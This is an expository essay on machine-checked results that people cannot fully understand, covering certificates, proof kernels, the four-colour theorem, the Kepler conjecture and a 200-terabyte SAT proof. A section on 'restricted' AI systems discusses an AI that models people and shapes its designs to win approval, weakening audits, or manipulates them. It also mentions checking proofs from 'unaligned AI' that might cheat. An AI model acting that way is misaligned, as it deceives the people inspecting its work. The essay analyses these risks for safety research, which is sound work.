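# Machine results that can be checked but not understood

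## What it means to check a result without understanding it

Computers now produce mathematical proofs, game moves and algorithms that people can confirm are right, or watch succeed, without anyone being able to explain why they are right. The most extreme case so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are spread. He had found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of computer code, too many for any person to digest. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean, the language of the code, had run it through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it.

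People can come up with a result, check it or understand it. Checking it means confirming by a fixed procedure that it is correct, with or without grasping why. Understanding it means being able to explain it, adapt it to a related problem and reuse it. Mathematicians knew long before computers that a person can do one of these without the others.

### Cole's factorization

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents *n*, including 67, for which he claimed that 2^*n* − 1 is prime. Corry points out in *Hunting Prime Numbers* that Mersenne clearly had not tested every number on the list. More than two centuries later, the French number theorist Édouard Lucas devised a test that can show such a number to be composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding any of its factors. He announced that, by his calculations, 2^67 − 1 was composite. But Corry finds Lucas's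 statements on the matter contradictory, and Lucas continued to trust Mersenne's list because he supposed Mersenne had a method that had since been lost.

Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, settled the question at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society on October 31, 1903. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave the factors:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

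Decades later, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell told a story in which Cole walked to the blackboard, worked out both sides by hand without a word, and sat down to applause. Bell also reported that the search had taken Cole "three years of Sundays". Corry doubts the story because the society's *Bulletin* has no record of a silent lecture and Bell is the only source for the three years.

The search was hard. Cole knew from theory that any factor had to leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608. Using this and similar conditions, he searched the first sixteen million numbers and found no factor. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, *x*² − *y*², which would give the factors as *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Conditions on the remainders of *x* narrowed the candidates, in the case that succeeded, to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760*k* + 1,160,932,384. Further sifting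 left *k* = 287, which gives *x* = 381,015,982,504 and *y* = 380,822,274,783. Their sum and difference are the two factors.

A patient schoolchild can check all this with one long multiplication of Cole's factors, but the multiplication doesn't explain why 2^67 − 1 is composite. For 2^66 − 1, there is an explanation. Since 66 is 2 × 33, the number equals 4^33 − 1, and 4^*m* − 1 is always a multiple of 3. The same reasoning works for every composite exponent, so anyone who understands it can explain infinitely many cases and predict new ones. No such reason is available to explain why, among prime exponents, 2^61 − 1 is prime and 2^67 − 1 is not.

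### Certificates

Computer scientists would call Cole's two factors a certificate, meaning data that comes with an answer and lets a simple procedure confirm it without repeating the search. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs for complex tasks should deliver a certificate with every output. One of their examples is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be given two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. A conventional program outputs only yes or no, and its user has to trust the answer. A certifying program outputs yes with a colouring, or no with a closed loop made of an odd number of links. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number of links is odd, so one such loop proves that the answer is no.

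The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or the theorem that every network without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. But McConnell and colleagues insist that the user should easily see why the certificate proves the answer. For Cole's number, that requires knowing what "composite" means. So checking takes some understanding, but only a little, and the amount doesn't grow with the difficulty of the search.

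*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. A checker needs only to confirm the equation and that 18 divides both numbers. The certificate shows that this output is correct but gives no assurance about the program's next one.

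Checkers tend to be far simpler than the programs whose output they check. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, the description and code of one program for matching up the points of a network fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. But when Alkassar and colleagues set out to formally prove the checker correct, they discovered that it never tested whether the proposed matching used only links that exist in the network.

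Certificates are also not always available. Multiplying two factors shows that their product is composite, but no multiplication can show that a number is prime. Cole considered an earlier proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory", so he did a long computation of his own. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but they say that for many problems nobody has yet thought of a suitable certificate.

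### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

The most general kind of certificate for a mathematical theorem is a formal proof, which Harrison (2008) defines as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that a mechanical process can verify it. The mathematician Thomas Hales describes how his colleagues, in journal proofs, leave out routine steps, assume an enormous amount of context and rely on intuition wherever a trained reader could supply the logic. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) calls a formal proof "less intuitive, and yet less susceptible to logical errors", because it contains every inference down to the axioms. Writing out every detail can make formal texts extremely long. By one calculation that Hales cites, the definition of the number 1 in the French group Bourbaki's system takes more than four trillion symbols with every abbreviation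 expanded.

People don't write out every step of a formal proof by hand. They use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or HOL Light. It has a library of earlier results and automation that fills in small steps. One part, the kernel, makes the final check and is designed to be the only part that anyone has to trust. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026), which describes using Lean to verify part of a blockchain system, explains that if the automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the user's script generates an explicit proof object, which goes to the kernel. The proof object is thus the certificate and the kernel is the checker. The kernel makes the same check whether a mathematician, a conventional program or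 an AI model found the proof.

The check is then only as reliable as the kernel, and one bug there can let a false statement through. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper about a large collaboration in Lean, describes the standard worst case, a bug that allows a proof of the proposition "False", from which every other statement follows. Designers keep kernels small to reduce this risk. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code, which implement ten rules of inference and three axioms. For comparison, Hales cites a rate of about one bug per hundred lines in commercial software, and fewer than one per ten thousand in the most reliable software, such as the space shuttle's. At the shuttle's rate, a 500-line kernel would have at most about a one-in-twenty chance of containing a bug. People can also read 500 lines in full, and logicians have studied HOL Light's kernel.

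Lean's kernel is bigger. In a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that it was about 20,000 lines and said he believed nobody had designed it to be as small as possible. Bugs have been found in kernels, so it helps that Lean's users can also export a proof object and run it through a separately written checker. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's checking process, encourages readers to write their own checker but warns that it will take longer than an afternoon.

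No kernel can establish that a theorem means what its author intended. In a simple example from Avigad and colleagues, if a system's definition of "mul" is not actually multiplication of whole numbers, then a flawless formal proof that mul *x y* = mul *y x* does not show that multiplication gives the same answer in either order. The developers of Lean have a procedure for checking proofs from sources that might cheat, among which they list "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose aims diverge from those of its users. The user writes the statement of the theorem in a trusted environment, and a tool then confirms that the proof proves exactly that statement. A person who accepts 17 million lines unread therefore still has the statement and the definitions behind it to read and understand.

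### Results that rest on tests or a win rate

Many machine results come with no proof. People usually test the program that produced them instead, running it on inputs whose correct outputs they already know by other means. McConnell and colleagues stress that testing can expose bugs but cannot show that there are none. Their example is the Pentium bug, a fault in the division circuits of an Intel processor in the 1990s.

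A game-playing program's record is evidence of a similar kind. A position in chess or Go has a definite value, which a search through every possible continuation would establish, but most positions have far too many continuations to search. People rely instead on the program's win rate, which comes from games against particular opponents and is much better evidence for the program's play as a whole than for any single move.

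Before Cole found the factors of 2^67 − 1, he had evidence of this weaker sort that it was composite. Lucas had announced that it was, and Cole had repeatedly failed to make a table of remainders come out as it would for a prime. He thought such failures gave "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that a number was composite. This conclusion was correct for 2^67 − 1. But Lucas had also announced that 2^89 − 1 was composite, and in 1911 R. E. Powers, a railroad employee with a calculating machine, found that it was prime.

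Even a sound method can leave nothing for others to check. In 1876 Lucas tested 2^127 − 1 for primality by moving pawns on a 127-by-127 board, work equivalent to about 120 squarings and as many divisions of 39-digit numbers. He did it once and kept no permanent record of the steps. The number is prime, but Lucas said only that he thought he had proved it.

### AI systems that know nothing about people

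The gap between checking and understanding bears on a proposal in AI safety. A restricted AI system is one whose builders made it to work in a single technical domain, such as mathematics or chip design, and kept it from learning about other things, including people. A human model is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge or react, whether the builders put it there or the system acquired it in training. A fully successful restricted system would contain no human models.

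Some safety researchers want AI systems that don't model humans, because human approval is less informative when the system has such a model. The online essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of an AI that designs a city's mass transit system, which people then inspect and find good. If the AI has no human model, the design most likely looks good because it is good. If it has one, the design may look good partly because the AI knows what people approve of, so the inspection is weaker evidence of quality. It also becomes harder to arrange an independent audit, meaning a check that the system has not been shaped to pass. The essay also raises the worry that a system with a good psychological model of people is already close to one that can manipulate them.

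But people have to use what a restricted system produces. Engineers must build the chip, repair it and adapt it to next year's product, so they need readable output, meaning output that a competent person can follow and use. Readability seems to depend on facts about people. In Hales's account, a journal proof is short enough to read because its author leaves out the routine steps, and which steps are routine depends on what mathematicians have been trained to see. A restricted system has no access to such facts, so its natural output is closer to a formal proof, which leaves out no steps as routine.

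A system that learns to write readably may have to learn about its readers, and then it loses the restriction that made it attractive. Builders may be able to avoid this if readability tracks some property of the text itself, such as its length, that they could measure without reference to people. The remaining option is to use results that a kernel has checked but nobody understands, and it isn't obvious when that is safe.

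The evidence on these questions comes from very different kinds of systems. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules and no human games. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers, also learned without human examples. Both are close to restricted systems, but anyone can verify AlphaTensor's results by algebra, while the only evidence for AlphaZero's moves is its win rate. The language models behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and *Thoughts on Human Models* gives training on human text as its example of how an AI is likely to acquire a human model. Lean's acceptance of Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is therefore evidence about checking, but not about what results a system that knew nothing about people would produce, or whether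 people could use those results.

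## Two computer-assisted proofs: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

The proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were hard to find, like Cole's factors, but they are also hard to check. Each consists of a written argument that reduces an infinite problem to a finite list of cases, and a computation that works through the list. Mathematicians could read the argument, but the list was too long to check reliably by hand, so they had to decide how far to trust the computer.

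### Kempe's argument for four colours

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that countries that share a border get different colours, provided each country is in one piece. Countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie, a former student of the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, raised the question in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976. They describe their method as extending the valid parts of an argument that Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published in 1879.

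Kempe assumed that some map needs five colours and considered such a map with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. He wanted to show that they are enough for this map too, which would contradict the assumption.

We need only consider maps with exactly three countries at each meeting point. Each country with *k* sides gets the number 6 − *k*. If the map has *F* countries and *E* border lines, the *k*'s add up to 2*E*, because each line borders two countries. Three lines end at each meeting point, so there are 2*E*/3 meeting points. Euler's formula (countries + meeting points = border lines + 2) then gives 6*F* = 2*E* + 12, so the numbers add up to 6*F* − 2*E* = 12. Since the sum is positive, at least one country has a positive number and therefore five sides or fewer.

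If the smallest map that cannot be coloured with four colours contained a country with three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map that can be. The three neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for the country when it is put back.

If the country has four neighbours, they may already use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Consider the chain of all countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing through only red and green countries. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour green, which frees red for the middle country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, part of it forms a closed loop with the middle country that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The chain of blue and yellow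 countries that starts at the blue neighbour cannot cross this loop to reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping blue and yellow along it frees blue.

Kempe made two colour swaps at once for a country with five neighbours. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that this part of the proof fails, because one swap can break up the chain that the other depends on.

### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

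A configuration is an arrangement of adjacent countries with given numbers of sides. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest map needing five colours. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them and cannot. Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of the countries with two, three, four and five sides, and he had shown that all but the last are reducible. His successors had to replace the five-sided country with larger configurations.

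Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, invented the standard way of proving a set unavoidable, which Haken named discharging. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, illustrates it with a set that Paul Wernicke found in 1904. The set has two configurations, a pair of adjacent pentagons and a pentagon adjacent to a hexagon. Suppose that a map contains neither configuration and has no country with fewer than five sides. A country with *k* sides is treated as having an electric charge of 6 − *k*, so a pentagon has charge 1, a hexagon 0, a heptagon −1 and an octagon −2. The charges total 12. Every pentagon then gives a fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours, all of which must have at least seven sides. This leaves the pentagons and hexagons with no charge. A heptagon could become positive only if it had six or more pentagons around it, but then two of the pentagons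 would be adjacent. An octagon gains at most 8/5, which leaves it negative, and larger countries end up lower still. No country now has a positive charge, which contradicts the unchanged total of 12, so the set is unavoidable.

Wernicke had hoped that his two configurations would prove reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed how to test larger ones. His best-known example is a diamond of four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. The ring has essentially 31 colourings. Wilson reports that sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond and that Kempe-style colour swaps turn the other fifteen into colourings that extend. Any colouring of the rest of the map can therefore be extended to the diamond, after swaps if necessary.

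The test is routine but becomes laborious as the ring grows. The number of ring colourings roughly triples with each additional country and reaches 199,291 for a ring of 14. In the 1960s Heesch's collaborator Karl Dürre programmed a computer to run the test. A typical configuration with a ring of 12 took about six hours, and some with a ring of 13 took up to 61. Heesch expected to need about ten thousand configurations, and he and Dürre estimated that testing them would take up to 50,000 hours of computing.

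Appel and Haken avoided much of this work by adapting the discharging rules to what a computer could test. When a positive charge ended up somewhere with no reducible configuration in or next to it, they could change the rules or try a larger configuration. They stopped when reducible configurations covered every place where a positive charge could remain. None of these had a ring larger than 14, and Wilson thinks they would almost certainly have failed at the time if they had needed larger rings. They put the final set at "some 1,500" configurations, while later authors give 1,476 or 1,482. The first version had nearly 2,000.

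Computers tested the configurations, but people also had much to check. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) counts 487 discharging rules and reports that Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, did checks by hand. Lipton recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that some details were wrong and had to be fixed. A reader could follow the strategy and see why it would prove the theorem. But the only reason to think that such a set of configurations exists was that Appel and Haken had produced one, and the only reason to think that its larger members are reducible was the program's output.

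### Later proofs of the four-colour theorem

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a much smaller proof on the same plan, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. It didn't explain the theorem, and a year later Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still called the result "not yet fully understood". The computation was also still far too long to check by hand, since 137 of the configurations have a ring of 14 and each of those requires about 20 million cases.

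In *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (Gonthier, 2008), Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research objects that both existing proofs combine text that people can reasonably inspect with code that they cannot. Running the code again is weak evidence because the most common fault is a programmer's mistake, which every run repeats. In 2000 he used the proof assistant Coq to prove formally that part of the 1997 code was correct. But his statement of what "correct" meant could have been wrong, so he decided to formalize the entire theorem and finished in 2005.

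Coq users can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same language. Gonthier wrote a program that tests configurations and proved once that any configuration that passes is reducible. The proof for each of the 633 configurations is then only two lines long, and Coq does the rest by running the program. Even when this involves checking 20 million cases, it is the same kind of step as confirming that 2 + 2 = 4.

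This part of the work took only a few months, part-time. The supposedly easy geometry took years, because mathematicians normally use pictures to argue about maps and a formal proof can't rely on them. Gonthier replaced each map with a finite set of points, called darts, and three functions that lead from one dart to the next around a country, around a meeting point and across a border. A program can then check whether the map fits on a flat sheet by evaluating a formula. He also found what was, as far as he knew, a new version of the Jordan curve theorem (a closed curve has an inside and an outside) for these structures.

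Gonthier concludes that formalization "compels us to understand why a proof works". He gained a better understanding of flat maps in general, but he left the list of 633 configurations as it was. The gain in trust is easier to measure. To check that Coq has proved the right theorem, a sceptic has to read about 40 lines that define maps and colourings and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

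Steinberger (2009), in *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations*, used 2,822 configurations, more than four times as many as the 1997 proof. He needed more because he admitted only those that pass the same simple, direct test as Birkhoff's diamond. Earlier sets also contained configurations that are reducible only by a further argument that involves modifying the map before colouring it.

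The newest proof uses more than 8,200 configurations and proves a stronger result. Earlier proofs guaranteed one place where a map can be simplified. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, show that in a large map the number of such places is proportional to the map's size. An algorithm can then simplify the map in many places at once, so the time it needs to colour a map with *n* countries grows like *n* log *n*, compared with *n*² for the method from the 1990s. Earlier proofs looked for reducible configurations where the charge is positive after discharging, and this one shows that they also occur in large areas where the charge is zero everywhere.

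The computation behind the new proof covers more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods. A program sorts them into groups that it can treat together, and a machine with 256 cores finishes all the checks within a couple of hours. According to the paper, nobody needs to look at the configurations. The researchers want people to read the argument and the program, and they used a computer wherever the code was simpler to understand than the corresponding analysis by hand. They decided against a formal proof, which would have required a formal account of the programming language C++ and a far larger computation than Gonthier's. Their proof gives readers more insight than Gonthier's but less certainty. They did ask Google's AI model Gemini to check the work, but they warn that this guarantees nothing.

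### Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramids greengrocers make with oranges. The balls in these pyramids fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

A packing has infinitely many balls, so the proof has to reduce the claim to one about a single ball and its neighbours. An obvious way is to assign each point of space to the nearest ball. This division leads to a proof for discs in the plane, but it fails in three dimensions, because neighbours can crowd around one ball so that its share of space is a regular dodecahedron, smaller than each ball's share in Kepler's packing. Such crowding cannot continue throughout space, but examining one share at a time doesn't reveal that. According to Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof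 of the Kepler Conjecture*, much of the effort went into designing a better division.

In the current version of the proof, the main claim about a single ball is that a weighted count of the balls near it never exceeds 12. All the balls have radius 1, so the centres of two touching balls are 2 apart. Each ball whose centre lies at a distance *t* between 2 and 2.52 from the centre of the given ball counts for (2.52 − *t*)/0.52. A ball that touches the given ball therefore counts for 1, and one at distance 2.52 counts for 0. In Kepler's packing every ball touches twelve others, so the sum is exactly 12.

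Suppose some arrangement exceeds 12. Hales represents the surrounding balls as a network drawn on a sphere, with a node for each ball and links between balls that are close together. The network of a counterexample would have to meet a long list of conditions, including that each face has between three and six sides. Hales calls a network that meets all the conditions "tame". A computer program lists every tame network, and the remaining task is to show that none of them corresponds to a real arrangement of balls.

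For each network, the distances and angles would have to satisfy a system of inequalities, most of which involve complicated functions. Hales replaces each complicated quantity with a new variable and keeps only simple linear relations between the variables. If the simplified system has no solution, neither has the original. A short certificate can show that a linear system has no solution. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives the example *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6, *x* ≥ 5 and *y* ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704*x* + 0.00032*y* ≤ 8.2176. But since *x* is at least 5 and *y* is at least 0, the left-hand side is at least 8.52. The number 0.704 is the certificate, as the two factors were for Cole. For about half of the networks the simplified system does have a solution, and the program then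 has to split the problem into cases.

The proof also depends on nearly a thousand inequalities with up to six variables, which computers prove by calculating with intervals instead of single numbers. To show that *x* − arctan *x* is positive for *x* between 1 and 2, for example, a program calculates an interval that must contain all the values of the expression. A crude calculation gives −0.11 to 1.22, which includes negative numbers and so doesn't prove the claim, but a more careful one gives 0.108 to 0.927, which does. When even the careful method gives too wide an interval, the program divides the range of the variables into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation on each.

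### What the referees could certify

Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Plus Magazine reported that it consisted of 250 pages of conventional argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data. Twelve experts began reviewing it in 1999. They had reason to be careful because earlier in the decade Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a 100-page proof of the same conjecture, which most mathematicians no longer accept. Hales had published counterexamples to parts of Hsiang's proof.

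After four years the panel gave up. Its head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not completely certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof later either. MacPherson had hoped that a full verification would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs, and he said that they had failed.

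The referees had checked many individual assertions in detail and, according to the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, found them "essentially correct in every case". Like tests of a program, these checks made them confident in the whole proof without certifying the parts they hadn't checked. The full proof wasn't published until 2006. The editors of the *Annals* also adopted a policy under which "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line", and referees instead examine how the authors have guarded against mistakes.

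### The Flyspeck project

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof, which he called Flyspeck after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He says he started it because he was frustrated with the refereeing and believed that formal proofs would become central to mathematics. The project had to formalize the written text and verify the three computations: the list of tame networks, the linear systems and the inequalities with up to six variables. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh did most of the work.

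*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes a plan to use three proof assistants, including Coq for the difficult inequalities. In the end the groups used two, producing the list of networks in Isabelle and everything else in HOL Light.

The collaborators completed the proof in 2014, and *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published their account in 2017. Hales estimates that the proof took about 20 person-years and runs to about half a million lines of code. An ordinary computer needs about five hours to check the main part, a few hours for the list of networks, and about 15 hours for the 43,078 linear systems. The inequalities, which the team split into more than 23,000 pieces, took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014. That October, a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

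Hales and his collaborators formalized a different proof from the one the referees had read. As Hales revised the text for formalization, it grew to almost 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a new way of dividing up space that made the text much simpler but gave the computer more cases to check. Hales adopted it, and the written part is now about 300 pages. Over the same period the list of networks grew from more than 5,000 to 18,762. As Hales and colleagues point out, Flyspeck therefore doesn't show that the 1998 proof was free of errors.

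The collaborators corrected hundreds of small errors, the most significant of which was in the written part, in the proof's most technically demanding argument. They also found a bug in the program that listed the networks, but the original computation had never run the faulty lines, so its output was correct. The referees were right to be confident that the proof was essentially sound, but they had missed an error in the part they could read.

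The formal proof still requires some trust in people. Isabelle and HOL Light cannot exchange theorems automatically, so somebody translated the theorem about the list of networks by hand, and HOL Light accepts it as an assumption. Hales and colleagues call this their greatest vulnerability to error, although the translation involves no mathematical reasoning. They also combined the inequalities using a modified HOL Light that accepts theorems proved in other sessions. They advise auditors to examine this version, assuming malicious intent and not arguing that an innocent mistake is improbable.

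### The dispute about surveyability

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, reprinted in Tymoczko (1986), he held that an ordinary proof convinces mathematicians, can be written out formally, and is surveyable, meaning that one person can go through it and take it in as a whole. Nobody had surveyed the proof that Appel and Haken's configurations are reducible. Mathematicians believed it because a computer program had reported success and they had reasons to think the machine and the program were reliable. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem accepts a kind of experiment as a source of mathematical knowledge.

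The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. People need to survey a proof to check it, and a computer gives them another way to check. On this view, mathematicians had changed how they check proofs without changing their concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker doubted that anything new had happened. Ordinary proofs often contain long calculations, and readers who accept them rely on experience of how reliable people are at calculating. If relying on such experience is an experimental element, mathematics had that element before computers. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace the contrast between proofs and experiments to Ludwig Wittgenstein and think that some of the alleged problems dissolve once this contrast is properly understood.

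Later events favour the replies on the reliability of programs. In 1979 nobody had proved that the four-colour programs were correct, and people's confidence in them did rest on experience with software. After the work of Gonthier and the Flyspeck collaborators, one has to trust only a proof assistant, the hardware, a short list of definitions and, for the Kepler conjecture, a translated statement. They achieved this by improving the means of checking, which fits Teller's view. The record of surveyable arguments also supports Detlefsen and Luker. Anyone could survey Kempe's proof, but nobody pointed out its mistake for eleven years, and the worst error in Hales's proof was in the text rather than the programs.

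Tymoczko was right, however, that nobody had surveyed the proof, and nobody has since. Gonthier's formal proof doesn't even contain the millions of cases, because when Coq runs a program inside a proof, the proof object doesn't record the computation. Appel and Haken thought that a bright high-school student might one day find a short proof, or that none might exist. Fifty years later, Inoue and colleagues report that every correct proof of the theorem still uses computers for cases that people could not realistically check. The Kepler conjecture also has no known proof that a person can read in full, and Hales's text still depends on three programs.

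AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to write. In October 2026, The Indian Express quoted a guest post by Hales on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Hales recalled the 20 years of work that Flyspeck took and wrote that automatic formalization "has become a practical reality in 2026". An AI system could probably produce another Flyspeck with far less labour, but that would not make the proof one that anyone could survey.

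Whether people can read a proof still affects what they can do with it. Kempe's proof was wrong, but Heawood followed it well enough to extract a correct proof that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken built on its method. The computed parts of the later proofs have been useful in a narrower way. Gonthier reused the 633 configurations of the 1997 proof, and Inoue and colleagues included Steinberger's list in their own. Both used the lists as data for a program, without needing to know why any particular configuration was on them.

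## A 200-terabyte proof: the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Appel, Haken and Hales either designed the cases in their proofs themselves or set the conditions that defined them. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, the computer scientists Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) published a proof in which a program also chose the cases, a million at the top level and billions below that. The proof answered a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize.

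A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Colouring the odd numbers red and the even ones blue doesn't work. No triple is all red, because two odd numbers add up to an even one, but the triple 6, 8 and 10 is all blue.

One can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, but one cannot do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Any such colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is its own proof, and a computer can check it in a second. For 7,825, the proof has to rule out all 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

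### Encoding and splitting the problem

The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Their formula has one variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple contributes two clauses, which are conditions joined by "or". One requires at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. For the numbers up to 7,825, this gives 18,944 clauses.

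Heule and his colleagues then simplified the formula. A triple can be ignored if one of its numbers belongs to no other triple, because that number can be coloured last, in a colour that keeps the triple from being all red or all blue. Repeating this step left 14,672 clauses. Swapping red and blue in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so they could fix the colour of one number. They chose 2,520, which occurs most often in the formula.

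The next step was to split the problem. Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, illustrate this with the smaller puzzle of colouring the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* of three different numbers is all one colour. If 1 and 3 are both blue, then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. That makes 6 blue, because 2 + 4 = 6, and 7 and 9 red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But then 2 + 7 = 9 is all red. This rules out 128 of the 512 colourings at once, and six arguments like it rule out all of them.

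In the real problem, the program chose which numbers to split on by trying out a colour, working out the consequences and measuring how much they tightened the formula. It produced a million cases, each assuming colours for 12 to 49 numbers, and then split each case again. A second solver worked through the smaller cases. It guesses colours until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that excludes the combination of guesses responsible.

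The researchers estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor-hours with the program's usual settings. Heule adjusted the constants in the splitting rule by hand, which reduced the time to about 35,000 hours, 21,900 for splitting and 13,200 for solving. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. Heule and Kullmann admit that nobody can currently tell in advance whether a solver's "magic" will be enough for a given problem. So people didn't fully understand why the search succeeded, either.

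### What each step of the refutation certifies

SAT solvers are complicated programs, so their answers need checking. In *Brute trust*, Heule recalls worrying about a technique in a leading solver that the solver's developer considered "experimentally correct" after testing it on a million small problems. Solvers now write out a refutation, a list of clauses that a separate program can check.

Four clauses are enough to show how this works:

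- *a* or *b*
- *a* or not *b*
- not *a* or *b*
- not *a* or not *b*

No choice of true and false satisfies all four, and a refutation needs only two lines. The first line is the clause "*a*". The checker tests it by assuming that *a* is false. The first clause then forces *b* to be true and the second forces *b* to be false, a contradiction. So *a* must be true, and the checker adds "*a*" to the list. The second line is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Since *a* is true, the third clause forces *b* to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. The checker reached this contradiction without assuming anything, so the four original clauses have no solution.

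In this example, any solution of the earlier clauses would also satisfy the new one. The proof format also allows steps that discard some solutions, as long as at least one remains if there were any. Fixing the colour of 2,520 is one such step. In both cases the checker confirms that the step is valid, but the refutation does not show why the solver chose that clause or what it contributes to the proof.

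The proof contains one refutation for each of the million cases, and one more to show that the cases cover every possibility. It takes almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Since that was still too much to share, Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that contains only the case splits. Anyone can use it to regenerate the refutations in about 13,000 processor-hours and check them in another 16,000. Checking this proof took almost half as long as finding it, a far larger fraction than for Cole's factors.

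### Verifying the checker and the encoding

Heule and his colleagues used a checker that had not been proved correct. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, wrote a checker in Coq, proved it correct there and had Coq turn it into an ordinary program, which they used to verify the 200-terabyte proof.

That still left the question of whether the formula expressed the mathematical problem. The original program that generates the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can read it. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp still addressed the question in Coq, in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*. The combined account, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, also covers the simplifications and the splitting into cases. To make the checking efficient, the researchers had to add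 detail to the refutations, which roughly doubled their size. They didn't claim to have found a flaw in the original proof.

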